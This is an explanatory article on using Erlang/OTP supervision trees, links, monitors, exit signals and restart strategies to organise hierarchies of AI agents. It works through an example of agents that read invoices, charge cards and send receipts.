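# Erlang supervision trees and linked processes as a pattern for hierarchies of AI agents

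## Supervised processes in Erlang and hierarchies of AI agents

Erlang is a programming language that the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson began developing in 1986 for telephone exchange software. An Erlang program consists of many small running programs, called processes, which have separate memories and communicate by messages. Programmers usually arrange them in a supervision tree. Workers at the ends of the branches do the program's work, and supervisors above them start the workers, monitor them and restart any that fail. Engineers now apply the same arrangement to AI agents, which are programs that are built around a language model and can start other agents to help with a task. The match is imperfect because an Erlang supervisor does none of the work itself, while an agent that directs other agents does much of it and can make mistakes.

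### Telephone exchanges that had to keep running

Joe Armstrong, a computer scientist who worked on Erlang from its beginnings, describes in *A History of Erlang* (2007) telephone exchanges that had to handle tens or hundreds of thousands of transactions at once and allow software changes without interrupting service. According to his doctoral thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003), an exchange was typically out of service for less than two hours in 40 years, or about three minutes a year. An exchange's software could run to several million lines. Armstrong assumed that a program of that size still contains errors after careful testing, and asked how to build a system that behaves reasonably anyway.

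Part of Erlang's design came from Ericsson's older telephone exchanges. One of them, the AKE, stored call data in chains of memory addresses, and mistakes in those addresses caused many errors. Its successor, the AXE, eliminated these errors through hardware protection and by copying data. Erlang's designers also adopted the AXE engineers' rule that a failure should affect only the transaction in which it happens, so that one caller can lose the line without interrupting other calls.

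Erlang builds that rule into the language through its processes. Armstrong asks programmers to think of two processes on one computer as if they ran on physically separate machines. They share no memory, so a message is always a copy. The sender does not wait for the receiver, because a faulty receiver could then block it forever. Links and exit signals can notify a process that another has ended, and why. Armstrong concedes that the isolation is limited, because all the processes still draw on the same processor and the same total memory, and one that uses too much of either can slow down the rest.

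Erlang's runtime system manages its own processes, and starting one is far faster than starting an operating-system process. Armstrong's rule of thumb is to use one process for each activity that is truly concurrent in the real world, and he estimates that a telephone exchange with 10,000 simultaneous sessions would need about 100,000 processes. If processes were slow to start, programmers would have to put several calls into each one, and a single fault would end all of those calls.

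OTP, originally the Open Telecom Platform, is the set of standard libraries and design rules that Ericsson put together for Erlang from 1996. Its main contribution is a set of ready-made process types, called behaviours, for servers, state machines, event handling and supervisors. Each behaviour provides generic code, and the programmer adds a module for the particular case. Supervisors leave the programmer the least to write because they differ only in the children they supervise, according to Erlang/OTP's official guide, *OTP Design Principles*. Ericsson released Erlang and OTP as open source in 1998. Elixir, a later language, runs on Erlang's virtual machine, the BEAM, and uses the same libraries.

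### What "let it crash" means

Erlang programmers sum up their way of handling errors as "let it crash". The slogan has a fairly narrow meaning: when a process meets a condition for which its programmer made no provision, it ends at once, and some other process takes care of recovery. Armstrong illustrates this with a program that turns instructions for a microprocessor into numeric codes. The specification gives two:

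```erlang
asm(load)  -> 1;
asm(store) -> 2.
```

Armstrong doesn't add a third line to catch all other instructions, because any number it returned would be a guess, and that guess would end up in the finished machine code. When the program encounters the instruction `jump`, the process therefore fails, and the runtime system reports which function failed and on what input.

The argument for stopping a component as soon as it hits an error is older than Erlang. Armstrong takes it from other writers, including Jim Gray, who described the fault-tolerant Tandem computers. A component that continues after an error may do more damage, and the longer a fault takes to show, the harder it is to trace.

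When an Erlang process fails, a different process does the repair. Armstrong's argument for this starts from hardware. If a whole computer dies, no code on it can fix anything, so a second computer has to notice and respond. He wanted one mechanism for every kind of failure, so Erlang handles a bug in a process the same way as a dead machine. Separating repair from normal work also means the worker's code covers only the normal case, and the recovery code is similar enough from one program to the next to be kept in a library.

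Programmers should still handle errors they can foresee. Armstrong distinguishes exceptions, where the runtime system does not know what to do, from errors, where the *programmer* does not know. Opening a missing file raises an exception, but if the programmer knows what should happen next, the code should catch the exception and do it. Data from outside should also be checked once, when it enters the system. In *Let It Crash (But Not Everything)*, a conference talk for Elixir programmers, Harrow and Lane draw much the same line between "expected" errors and "exceptional" crashes, and warn that applying "let it crash" blindly to every process leads to cascading failures. A program that crashes when a payment service returns "card declined" is unfinished, because that is an ordinary response.

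Armstrong also wants a permanent log of the reason for each failure, so that somebody can correct the program later. Until then, the restart keeps the service running, but the bug is still in the code.

Most of the code can be allowed to fail, but some of it has to be correct. The programming rules that come with Erlang, which Armstrong reprints in an appendix to the thesis, call this part the *error kernel* and make identifying it the first step of a design. The rules compare it to the kernel of an operating system. An application that crashes harms only itself, but everything depends on the kernel. In a telephone system, the error kernel often contains an in-memory database that records the state of the hardware.

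Processes have different roles under the same rules. An ordinary worker is allowed to contain errors, a "trusted worker" is not, and a supervisor watches other processes and restarts them. *Who Supervises The Supervisors?*, a chapter of the online tutorial Learn You Some Erlang, describes workers in general as "usually not trusted". Supervisors plausibly belong in the error kernel. Most have another supervisor above them, but the one at the top of the tree does not.

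### AI agents and a month's accounts

An AI agent combines a large language model, which produces text, with ordinary software called scaffolding. The model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that usually names a function and the values to pass to it. The scaffolding runs the function and adds the result to the model's conversation. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that managing risk is hard for such systems because the model's unpredictability compounds with each decision the agent makes on its own in a real environment.

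Many tool calls only fetch information. Others change something outside the agent's own software, for example by making a payment, sending an email or putting a new version of a website online. Such a change is an *external side effect*, and it remains in place when the agent crashes and restarts.

One agent can also use another as a tool. The agent that divides up a task is called the *orchestrator*, and the agents it starts are called its *subagents*. In the documentation of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, the main agent handles all routing and decides when and how to call each subagent.

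Take a small company that leaves the closing of its monthly accounts to agents. An orchestrator receives the instruction and starts three subagents:

- The invoice subagent reads the month's invoices and lists who owes how much.
- The charging subagent charges the customers' cards through a payment service.
- The receipt subagent emails a receipt to each customer who has paid.

The invoice subagent changes nothing in the outside world, so the company can rerun it for only the model's fees. The charging subagent moves money, and the receipt subagent sends messages that the company can't take back. The charging and receipt subagents also each depend on the one before, so a wrong amount in the invoice list leads to a wrong charge and then a wrong receipt.

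Any of the four agents can fail. The invoice subagent may get a file that its tools cannot open, the payment service may stop responding halfway through the list, and the orchestrator's conversation may grow longer than its model's context window.

### Why engineers see a match

A system of AI agents resembles a telephone exchange. Each agent has its own conversation, which the others cannot access, and agents communicate by sending each other text. An exchange runs a very large number of sessions, most of them waiting for somebody to dial or hang up, and an agent likewise spends much of its time waiting for a model or a tool to respond. The engineer who built Symphony, OpenAI's orchestrator for coding agents, chose Elixir for it. In *Building Symphony*, on frantic.im, he writes that agent threads "map really well into BEAM processes".

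Systems of AI agents also resemble Erlang systems in expecting failure. In *Wactorz* (2026), where a language model writes the code that the agents run, faults are "expected rather than exceptional", which is nearly the assumption Armstrong started from with telephone software. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a proposal for organisations of agents, adds a reason for restarting that Ericsson never had. A replacement agent that starts without the old conversation is free of whatever had confused or contaminated its predecessor.

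Setas, a developer who runs his one-person company with eight agents, argues enthusiastically for supervision trees in *Why Erlang's Supervision Trees Are the Missing Piece for AI Agents*. He writes that his agents crash regularly and that most agent frameworks assume they will not. He points to the small size of a BEAM process, about two kilobytes, and to the scheduler, which stops one busy agent from starving the others of processor time. His evidence is indirect, because the system he describes ran on Node.js, a JavaScript runtime, with locks and file repairs he had coded by hand. He infers from his troubles there that the BEAM would have prevented most of them. That may well be right, but he did not run the agents on the BEAM to compare.

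Setas also acknowledges that agents differ from the stateless web servers most restart tools are designed for. An agent halfway through a task has built up context that a restart can lose, and repeating the lost work means paying for the model calls again. Some failures don't involve a crash, such as when an agent gets stuck in a loop and spends $50 on model usage while its process stays healthy.

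Process isolation protects the memory of each process, but agents often share resources outside memory. Setas's eight agents kept their common knowledge in one file, and when two of them wrote to it at the same time, the second write erased the first without an error message. In frantic.im's stress test of Symphony, parallel agents working on a simple application with no agent-specific setup kept breaking each other's work, although Symphony itself ran without trouble. Armstrong had warned that when two processes share a resource, an error in one can corrupt it for both. A BEAM process that owned Setas's file and handled one request at a time would have prevented the lost writes if every agent had gone through it. It would not have prevented two agents from making incompatible changes to the same program.

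Armstrong's supervision trees were meant to express a hierarchy of *tasks*, in which a system that cannot do what it should falls back on something easier. To recover, the system could "restart the worker or failing this try to do something simpler". Adaptations of his scheme to AI agents tend to lose this fallback, and Setas's summary includes only the restart. For the company's accounts, the simpler task seems at least as useful as the restart. If the charging subagent keeps failing, the system could list the unpaid invoices for a bookkeeper to work through by hand, which is safe, though not as good as completing the month's accounts.

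### Supervisors and "supervisor agents"

The AI industry uses the word "supervisor" in a second sense that is easy to confuse with Erlang's. In LangChain's "supervisor pattern", a central "supervisor agent" coordinates specialised agents, such as one for a calendar and one for email. Databricks, a data company, describes multi-agent systems as typically led by such an agent. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of a mortgage assistant, whose supervisor agent works out whether a customer's question concerns an existing mortgage, a new one or something general, and passes it to the right subagent. More generally, the supervisor agent draws up a plan and carries it out across the team.

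All of these are orchestrators, which do the difficult work of interpreting requests, making plans and judging results. An OTP supervisor only starts, watches, restarts and stops the processes on its list of children, following fixed rules. *Supervision Without Blocking* (2026) describes it as a synchronous, single-threaded process, so it deals with one event at a time. It cannot check whether an invoice is correct, because it never receives one.

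An Erlang supervisor is deliberately simple. In Armstrong's hierarchy, simpler software handles the fallback tasks, so that each fallback is more likely to succeed than the task it replaces. Putting a language model in charge of recovery reverses this, because the rest of the system then depends on one of its least predictable parts when something fails.

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) shows some of the ways a model-based supervisor can fail. It tests a "SupervisorAgent" that watches other agents, shortens the material they read and steps in when they waste effort. The component did well on benchmarks, but it could invent or omit important details when it compressed very long inputs, some over 200,000 characters. Its advice sometimes failed to get an agent out of a loop, and it risked getting caught in an endless round of corrections itself. The remedy was a hard limit of two interventions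 per subtask, an ordinary counter that is closer to how an OTP supervisor works than to a model's judgment.

Some designs deliberately make supervisors responsible for both restarting workers and reviewing their work. The supervision tree in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* places a specialist lead above each temporary worker, then a review stage, and a human at the top. Review is needed to catch mistakes that do not cause a crash. But reviewers can also be mistaken, and the part of the system that restarts workers must always function, so it seems safer to keep the two roles separate.

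For the monthly accounts, that means treating the orchestrator as one more worker. An OTP supervisor sits above the orchestrator and the three subagents, and restarts whichever of the four crashes. The orchestrator still decides what to do about an illegible invoice. If it misreads the list and has the charging subagent bill the same customer twice, no process crashes, so the supervisor does nothing. The error kernel of this system would therefore need both the supervisor and a reliable record of which cards the company has already charged, kept by ordinary code that no model can override.

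## How links, monitors and exit signals work

A supervisor learns of crashes through links and exit trapping, which are part of the Erlang language, so any process can use them. In the mailing-list exchange *supervisors, gen_server:terminate/2, and trap_exit*, Hebert (2015) stresses that these primitives "operate below OTP" and that OTP cannot change how they work. Agents linked this way are therefore subject to the language's rules, one of which has an awkward result for an orchestrator that finishes its job.

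### What happens when a process ends

Suppose the process that runs the charging subagent divides by zero while adding up an invoice. According to Erlang/OTP's *Processes*, a chapter of the language's reference manual, its end goes like this:

1. The process ends with an exit reason, which can be any Erlang value. After a run-time error, the reason is a pair that contains the error and a trace of the function calls that led to it. A process that has no more code to execute ends with the reason `normal`, and a process can also pick its own reason by calling `exit(Reason)`.
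2. The runtime system releases what the process held inside Erlang, such as its in-memory tables and its registered name. (A process can register a name, for example `charging`, so that others can send it messages without knowing its identifier.)
3. Exit signals go out to all linked processes, and every process that was monitoring the dead one gets a `'DOWN'` message.

Erlang releases a terminating process's registered name before it sends exit signals, so the name `charging` is already free when the supervisor receives the exit signal, and a replacement can register it at once.

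When a process exits, Erlang releases only the resources it provides. If the process was running native code, such as a C library loaded into the runtime system, the runtime cannot force that code to stop. An agent that runs a small language model this way could appear dead to every other process while the model still occupies the processor.

An exit signal carries the identifiers of its sender and receiver, the exit reason, and a flag that marks whether it came through a link. The message from a monitor looks like this, where `Ref` identifies the monitor and `Pid` the process that ended:

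```erlang
{'DOWN', Ref, process, Pid, Reason}
```

A process receives signals automatically and can't reject them. An exit signal can therefore end an orchestrator in the middle of a two-minute wait for its model. A `'DOWN'` message, by contrast, sits in the receiver's message queue until the receiver's code reads it, so an orchestrator that only waits for the model will detect a dead subagent up to two minutes late. Making the model call in a separate process avoids the delay. Either way, the message goes to the scaffolding, and the model gets no information about the crash unless the scaffolding adds it to the conversation.

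### Why links go both ways and monitors do not

Links are modelled on a wire in old telephone exchanges. Armstrong credits the idea to Mike Williams, a colleague in Ericsson's computer science laboratory. Each analogue telephone had three wires to the exchange, and the third, the C wire, ran through every relay the call was using. When there was a fault or either caller hung up, the C wire was grounded, which freed everything connected to it.

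If one process in a linked group dies with an error, the others die too, unless they trap exits. Armstrong valued this because recovery is simpler when either the whole group is alive or none of it is. Links go both ways because the processes depend on each other. Two processes can have at most one link between them, so calling `link` again has no effect.

However, either process can remove the only link between them, and if one piece of code in the orchestrator calls `unlink`, all the other code in that process loses the link too.

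A monitor only notifies one process that another has ended. If the orchestrator monitors the charging subagent, it gets a `'DOWN'` message when the subagent ends, and it keeps running. The subagent gets no message if the orchestrator ends. Each call to `monitor` creates an independent monitor with its own reference and `'DOWN'` message. The orchestrator's main code and a logging library inside the same process can therefore each monitor the charging subagent, and either can stop monitoring without affecting the other.

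### Starting and linking in one step

In Erlang, `spawn` starts a process and `link` creates a link. Calling `spawn` and then `link` leaves a short gap in which either the calling process or the new one can end.

If the new process ends before the parent links to it, the parent receives the reason `noproc` ("no process") instead of the real cause of the crash. If the parent ends before linking, the new process keeps running with no link to anything. This is worse for agents, because a subagent that charges cards could then work through a list of them as an orphan.

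Erlang provides `spawn_link`, which starts and links a process as one indivisible operation, leaving no gap between the two steps. Its standard process types have matching functions called `start_link`.

### What an exit signal does to the receiver

By default, a process terminates when it receives an exit signal with any reason other than `normal`, and its linked processes then receive a signal with the same reason. A process can instead trap exits by calling `process_flag(trap_exit, true)`, which converts incoming exit signals into messages of the form `{'EXIT', Sender, Reason}`. Supervisors trap exits so that a child's crash doesn't terminate them.

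The outcome depends on the reason, on whether the signal came through a link or from an explicit call such as `exit(Pid, Reason)`, and on whether the receiver traps exits:

| Exit reason | How the signal was sent | Receiver does not trap exits | Receiver traps exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `normal` | Through a link | Nothing happens | Receives a message |
| `normal` | By an explicit call from another process | Nothing happens | Receives a message |
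| `kill` | Through a link | Ends with reason `kill` | Receives a message |
| `kill` | By an explicit call | Ends with reason `killed` | Ends with reason `killed` |
| Anything else | Through a link | Ends with the same reason | Receives a message |
| Anything else | By an explicit call | Ends with the same reason | Receives a message |

A signal sent through a link takes effect only if the link is still active when the signal arrives. A process that explicitly sends *itself* an exit signal with the reason `normal` ends, although the same signal from any other process would do nothing. A preview of a later edition of Erlang/OTP's *Processes* no longer has this exception. It also renames the explicit call to `exit_signal`, which should help beginners, since `exit` with one argument ends the caller and `exit` with two sends a signal to another process.

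If an operator stops the invoice subagent with `exit(Pid, kill)`, the subagent ends even if it traps exits. Its linked processes receive the exit reason `killed`, not `kill`. They can trap `killed` like an ordinary reason, so an operator can kill one process without necessarily killing everything linked to it.

If the subagent instead ends itself by calling `exit(kill)`, its linked processes receive the reason `kill`, the same reason the operator used. But because this signal comes through a link, a process that traps exits survives it. The Erlang/OTP documentation lists this difference among the language's "irregularities", which have been around too long to fix without breaking existing programs.

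An explicit `kill` is the reliable way to stop an agent process that traps exits and never reads its messages, for instance because it is stuck in a loop. However, the process gets no chance to clean up. If the charging subagent is waiting for the payment service to answer when the signal arrives, it can't record that a charge was under way. During shutdown, OTP's supervisors normally first send a signal that the process can trap.

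### A successful orchestrator can leave orphans

The first two rows of the table look harmless, but they mean that a process which ends normally does not stop the processes linked to it. Here is an orchestrator cut down to almost nothing:

```erlang
orchestrator() ->
    spawn_link(fun receipt_subagent/0),
    ok.
```

The orchestrator starts the receipt subagent with a link and then has no more code to run, so it ends with the reason `normal`. If the receipt subagent does not trap exits, the signal has no effect on it and it keeps sending emails as an orphan. If the orchestrator's last line were `exit(failed)`, the subagent would end too. Plain links therefore stop such subagents when the orchestrator crashes, but not when it finishes normally.

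The C wire freed the equipment after an ordinary goodbye as well as after a fault, but an Erlang link does not end the other process when one exits normally. This lets the orchestrator keep running after the invoice subagent finishes its list. Links are symmetric, though, so a subagent also keeps running after its orchestrator finishes.

In *Linked process (GenServer) not ending when Task ends*, a thread on an Elixir forum, a developer describes colleagues who opened network connections inside web requests and background jobs and never closed them. Each connection was a process linked to the job that had started it, and the developer had expected it to end with the job. But the jobs ended normally, which doesn't stop linked processes, so the connections piled up. An agent system could leak subagents in the same way, and those subagents may also keep running up charges for model calls or emailing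 customers.

One remedy is for the orchestrator to exit with a reason other than `normal`, conventionally `shutdown`, once its work is done. This stops all linked processes that don't trap exits, which may be more than the programmer intended. Whether a supervisor then restarts the orchestrator depends on its restart type. Another remedy, suggested in the forum thread, is a separate manager process that monitors the process that requested a connection and closes the connection when the `'DOWN'` message arrives. This works for every exit reason because monitors report normal exits too.

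### What OTP's standard server process adds

Most long-lived workers in an OTP program are `gen_server` processes, a ready-made type of server. Like any other process, a `gen_server` traps exits only if the programmer turns this on. If it does, OTP adds a rule about the server's parent.

Niskanen (2018), writing for the Erlang/OTP team at Ericsson, explains in *gen_server and exit(Pid, shutdown)* that a `gen_server` ends when it receives an `'EXIT'` message from its parent, the process that started it. In the code of an old release, quoted in *question on 'EXIT' messages delivered to exit-trapping gen_servers* (2009), the server's main loop carries the parent's identifier as an argument and checks each incoming message against it. When an `'EXIT'` message from the parent arrives, the server runs its clean-up function, `terminate`, and ends with the parent's exit reason, whatever that was.

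Trapping exits usually helps a process survive, but it makes a `gen_server` linked to its parent terminate when the parent exits normally. If the receipt subagent is a `gen_server` that the orchestrator started with `start_link`, it will terminate when the orchestrator finishes successfully only if it traps exits. Otherwise, it will keep running.

A server that does not trap exits terminates immediately when its parent crashes. If the parent ends normally, the manual's general rules and the leaked connections reported on the Elixir forum both indicate that the server keeps running. Erlang/OTP's *gen_server* documentation can mislead here, because it says that such a server "terminates immediately" when its parent ends.

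Programmers who write a process without `gen_server` have to make sure themselves that it ends when its parent does. Erlang/OTP's guide to such processes, *sys and proc_lib*, states that a process in a supervision tree should end with the same reason as its parent. If the process traps exits, its code must check for the parent's `'EXIT'` message and terminate when it arrives. A subagent written without `gen_server` that traps exits but lacks this code would keep running even after its orchestrator crashed.

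The parent rule also has limits that matter in a hierarchy of agents:

- It covers only the parent. `'EXIT'` messages from other linked processes go to a function called `handle_info`, and if the programmer hasn't written one, the default version logs the message and drops it. A `gen_server` that traps exits and is linked to a sibling will therefore log the sibling's crash and carry on.
- It depends on who started the server. If a supervisor starts the subagents, as OTP recommends, their parent is the supervisor, and the end of the orchestrator does not trigger the rule at all.
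- It may reach only one level down. A receipt subagent that ends because the orchestrator ended normally has the exit reason `normal` itself. If it had started a helper with a plain link, and the helper does not trap exits, the helper keeps running.
- It is not instant. A `gen_server` handles one message at a time, so one that is waiting for a model's answer has to finish that step before it reads the `'EXIT'` message.

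### When a signal arrives from a process that is still alive

The same signals work between nodes, which are separate running copies of the Erlang runtime system, often on different machines. If the connection between two nodes breaks, each process linked across it receives an exit signal with the reason `noconnection`, as if the other process had ended, but that process may still be running.

This follows from Armstrong's wish to handle a dead machine in the same way as a bug in a process. A remote machine that has lost power looks the same as one that has lost its network cable, so in both cases Erlang reports that the process has ended. This does little harm to a telephone call, which is over anyway if its two halves cannot reach each other. But a subagent that is charging customers may lose contact with the orchestrator's machine and still be connected to the payment service. If the system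 starts a replacement as soon as `noconnection` arrives, two subagents may be charging the same customers. A link offers some protection, because the cut-off subagent gets its own `noconnection` signal and ends if it does not trap exits, but the two machines may notice the break at different times.

It therefore seems wise to treat `noconnection` as "unknown", not "dead". The system can replace the invoice subagent immediately, though this will duplicate some model calls. Before replacing the charging subagent, it should check the payment service for charges that have already gone through.

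Timeouts are similarly ambiguous. A process that makes a request to a `gen_server` and waits for the reply sets a time limit. If the limit passes, the *caller* exits with the reason `timeout` unless it catches the error, but the server may well still complete the request. Since OTP 24, the runtime system has discarded the late reply. This keeps the reply out of the caller's message queue, but it also means that an orchestrator that stops waiting for a slow charge gets no confirmation if the charge later succeeds.

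### The only promise about order

Erlang's only guarantee about signal order is that if one process sends two signals to the same receiver, the second does not arrive before the first. The first may be lost if a connection between nodes fails. Erlang does not guarantee the order of signals from different senders.

The ordering guarantee covers messages, exit signals and `'DOWN'` notices, since all three count as signals. Suppose the charging subagent runs on the same node as the orchestrator, reports each successful charge to it, and then crashes. Every report the subagent sent reaches the orchestrator's queue before the `'DOWN'` message.

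The ordering guarantee applies only to signals with the same sender and receiver. Suppose the charging subagent sends its reports to a separate record process, which keeps the list of charged cards. The subagent reports that customer 14 has paid, then crashes. The orchestrator receives its `'DOWN'` message and queries the record process about customer 14. Because the report and the query come from different senders, the query may arrive first, and the record process would then reply that customer 14 has not paid.

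If the record process monitors the charging subagent too, it can wait to answer until its own `'DOWN'` message arrives, by which time it has every report the subagent sent it. This requires an ordinary monitor, because the `'DOWN'` message from a priority monitor, an option since OTP 28, jumps ahead of ordinary messages in the queue, including reports that arrived earlier. No ordering rule helps if the subagent crashes after the payment service has taken the money but before sending a report.

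### Which of the accounting agents to tie together

For the company's monthly accounts, with a supervisor above the four agents and the record process, the following arrangement seems sensible:

| Processes | Tie | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and each process below it | Link | The supervisor needs the exit signals in order to restart its children |
| Orchestrator, watching each subagent | Monitor | It has to know about a crash, but a crash should not cost it its conversation |
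| Each subagent, watching the orchestrator | Monitor | The message arrives even if the orchestrator ends normally |
| Record process, watching the charging subagent | Monitor | It can tell when it has the last report |
| An agent and the process that makes its model calls | Link | If either crashes, the other has nothing useful to do |
| Invoice, charging and receipt subagents among themselves | None | They work from finished lists, so a crash in one is no reason to stop another |

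The orchestrator and its subagents monitor each other instead of using links, so each side can decide what to do when the other ends. If the orchestrator ends, the invoice subagent can stop immediately. The charging subagent should wait for the result of the charge in progress, report it and then stop, while the receipt subagent might reasonably finish writing to the customers who have already paid. A link would stop all three mid-task if the orchestrator exited abnormally, and leave all three running if it exited normally.

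Monitors are weaker than links in that a `'DOWN'` message has an effect only if the receiver reads it and acts on it. If a process does not trap exits, a link ends it whatever its code is doing. A charging subagent stuck in a loop would never read the `'DOWN'` message, so the supervisor would have to stop it.

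## How a supervisor chooses what to restart and when to give up

When a subagent crashes, its supervisor follows settings that the programmer wrote before the program ran. *Supervisor Behaviour*, a chapter of Erlang/OTP's official design guide, divides these settings into two groups. The supervisor's own settings determine which siblings restart together and how many restarts it allows. Each child also has a *child specification*, which names the function that starts it and determines whether it restarts at all. Neither group lets the supervisor judge the particular crash, and it uses the exit reason only to tell a normal exit from an abnormal one.

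### Which siblings restart together

Suppose a supervisor starts the invoice, charging and receipt subagents in that order, and the charging subagent crashes. The restart strategy determines what happens to the other two:

| Restart strategy | Invoice subagent | Charging subagent | Receipt subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `one_for_one` | Keeps running | Restarts | Keeps running |
| `rest_for_one` | Keeps running | Restarts | Stops and restarts |
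| `one_for_all` | Stops and restarts | Restarts | Stops and restarts |

The default is `one_for_one`, which Learn You Some Erlang recommends for independent processes, or for those that can lose their state without affecting their siblings. `one_for_all` is for processes that cannot work without each other, such as two sides of a trade that would be out of sync if only one restarted. `rest_for_one` is for chains in which each process depends on those started before it.

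`one_for_one` suits the accounts as long as the subagents work from finished lists. Under `one_for_all`, a crash in the charging subagent would make the invoice subagent read every invoice again, with a second set of model calls, and would interrupt the receipt subagent while it was sending email.

A fourth strategy, `simple_one_for_one`, is a version of `one_for_one` in which all children run the same code and the program adds them at runtime. It would suit a company that uses twenty identical subagents to charge its customers.

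### Whether a child restarts at all

Each child also has a restart type. The supervisor always restarts a `permanent` child, restarts a `transient` child only after an abnormal end, and never restarts a `temporary` child. The default is `permanent`, which suits a server that should always be available but is dangerous for an agent with a task to finish. If the charging subagent is permanent, then when it finishes its list and ends normally, the supervisor immediately starts another with the same arguments. Unless something outside the subagent records the charges, the new one bills every customer again.

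The `transient` restart type seems to suit an agent because the supervisor restarts the process after a crash but not after a finished job. This works only if the exit reason reflects whether the job succeeded. Erlang/OTP counts `normal`, `shutdown` and `{shutdown, Term}` as normal exits. When a language model cannot read an invoice, its final answer usually states this and its process then exits with the reason `normal`, so the supervisor treats the job as done. If the programmer wants a restart in such a case, the scaffolding has to detect the failure and exit with a reason other than these three.

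`temporary` suits work that nobody should repeat without checking first, such as the charging subagent's. According to the current manual, a temporary child stays down even when the supervisor stopped it because of a sibling. Learn You Some Erlang differs, saying that a temporary process may restart if a permanent sibling crashes under `one_for_all`.

The restart type also determines whether the strategy applies. The reference manual, Erlang/OTP's *supervisor behaviour*, says that `rest_for_one` stops the later siblings only if the child that ended "is to be restarted". A transient invoice subagent can therefore finish its list without disturbing the others. But when a restart happens under `one_for_all`, the supervisor starts all the children, and the manual gives no exception for a transient child that had already finished. A crash elsewhere could therefore make a receipt subagent start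 over an hour after it sent its last email, which is another reason to make it temporary.

### Ending the group when the work is done

A group of agents that closes one month's accounts should shut down when the accounts are closed. For a long time OTP had no good way to arrange this. *EEP 56*, an Erlang Enhancement Proposal (Scott and Uhlig, 2021), lists the workarounds programmers used. Some had a child send its own supervisor an exit signal. Some had a child ask the supervisor one level up to stop the group, which risks a deadlock because the supervisor waits for the child to end while the child waits for an answer. Others allowed no restarts, so that the group shut down when one permanent child ended, but this prevented recovery from failures and filled the log with crash reports for successful jobs. A few modified a copy of OTP's supervisor source code.

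OTP 24 adopted Scott and Uhlig's solution. The programmer marks certain children as *significant* and sets the supervisor to shut down when any significant child ends (`any_significant`) or when the last one does (`all_significant`). A temporary significant child counts however it ends, but a transient one counts only if it ends normally, because the supervisor restarts it after a crash. A permanent child cannot be significant.

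If the orchestrator is transient and significant, then when it exits normally, the supervisor stops every other process in the group and then itself. This prevents the orphaned processes that an orchestrator leaves behind when it finishes successfully under plain links. The orchestrator must therefore not finish until the last receipt has been sent.

If the orchestrator were temporary, a sibling's crash could leave the rest of the group idle, with no orchestrator to direct it. Scott and Uhlig describe the odd case in which a supervisor stops a temporary child because a sibling crashed, and then doesn't restart it. Automatic shutdown doesn't happen either, because it applies only when a significant child ends by itself.

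### Children added while the program runs

An orchestrator usually decides during the job which subagents it needs, so they cannot all be on the supervisor's initial list of children. The orchestrator adds the others by calling `supervisor:start_child`. They then behave like any other children, with one exception that the Erlang/OTP documentation calls important. If the supervisor dies and its own supervisor restarts it, the added children do not return, because the new supervisor starts only those on the original list. Elixir's *DynamicSupervisor behaviour* describes a type of supervisor that always starts with no children and is made for adding them later.

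Supervision normally protects spawned subagents against their own crashes, but not against a crash or restart of their supervisor. After that, some other process has to know which subagents existed and ask for them again.

Learn You Some Erlang's *Building an Application With OTP* sorts a program's state into three kinds to decide which process should hold it. The supervisor can supply static state, such as a configuration, at every restart. A process can recompute the second kind, as the invoice subagent can by reading the invoices again. The third kind is data that no process can recompute, and it belongs in the error kernel. The list of subtasks and their results is partly of this third kind, because the model might divide up the job differently a second time, and no process should work out again whether customer 14 has paid.

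### One tree in full

The accounts can therefore use a tree with three children at the top, in this start order:

```text
accounts_sup (rest_for_one)
  1. task_record
  2. orchestrator
  3. subagent_sup (one_for_one)
       invoice subagent     transient, added while running
       charging subagent    temporary, added while running
       receipt subagent     temporary, added while running
```

The task record is the record process from earlier with a wider job: it stores the subtasks and their results as well as the charges. `subagent_sup` is an ordinary OTP supervisor with an empty list of children. The code for the top supervisor is short:

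```erlang
init(_Args) ->
    SupFlags = #{strategy => rest_for_one,
                 auto_shutdown => any_significant},
    Children =
        [#{id => task_record,
           start => {task_record, start_link, []}},
         #{id => orchestrator,
           start => {orchestrator, start_link, []},
           restart => transient,
           significant => true},
         #{id => subagent_sup,
           start => {subagent_sup, start_link, []},
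           type => supervisor}],
    {ok, {SupFlags, Children}}.
```

**The invoice subagent crashes.**

1. `subagent_sup` receives the exit signal and the orchestrator receives a `'DOWN'` message.
2. `subagent_sup` starts a replacement with the same arguments, for example the month and the folder of invoices. The other subagents, the orchestrator and the task record carry on.
3. The replacement is a new process with a new identifier, so the orchestrator's old monitor does not cover it. The simplest arrangement is for every subagent to report to the orchestrator when it starts, and for the orchestrator to monitor whatever reports.

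If the charging subagent crashes instead, `subagent_sup` does nothing further, because that child is temporary. The orchestrator compares the task record with the payment service and asks for a new charging subagent for the remaining customers.

**The orchestrator crashes.**

1. `accounts_sup` receives the exit signal. Under `rest_for_one` it must stop everything that started after the orchestrator, so it stops `subagent_sup`, which first stops the subagents, possibly in the middle of an action.
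2. `accounts_sup` starts a new orchestrator and then a new, empty `subagent_sup`. The task record has been running the whole time.
3. The new orchestrator has no conversation. It reads from the task record what is finished and what is not, and asks for subagents for the rest.

If the task record crashes, all three restart. This is right because neither the orchestrator nor its subagents can be relied on to reproduce what the record held. The record needs a copy on disk to restart from.

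The orchestrator starts before `subagent_sup` because, in the reverse order, an orchestrator crash would leave the old subagents running while a new orchestrator, with no record of them, started more. However, a supervisor starts its children one at a time and waits for each, so the orchestrator's start-up function runs before `subagent_sup` exists. If that function tries to start a subagent, it fails. If it sends a request to `accounts_sup` and waits for a reply, the two processes deadlock. Learn You Some Erlang meets the same deadlock while building a pool of worker processes, and solves it by having the server send itself a message, which it reads only after its start-up function has returned. In the accounts tree, it is safer for the start-up function of `subagent_sup` to send the orchestrator a message that `subagent_sup` exists. The orchestrator then also receives this message whenever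 `subagent_sup` restarts alone, with no subagents.

### Why the orchestrator is not the supervisor

Learn You Some Erlang gives the workers in its process pool a separate supervisor, although the pool's server already counts them and could supervise them too. Supervising them would give the server more responsibilities, make it more fragile, and duplicate a module that has had far more testing. These are also reasons not to let an orchestrator start and restart its own subagents, even though that would be simpler and the orchestrator already has to keep track of them.

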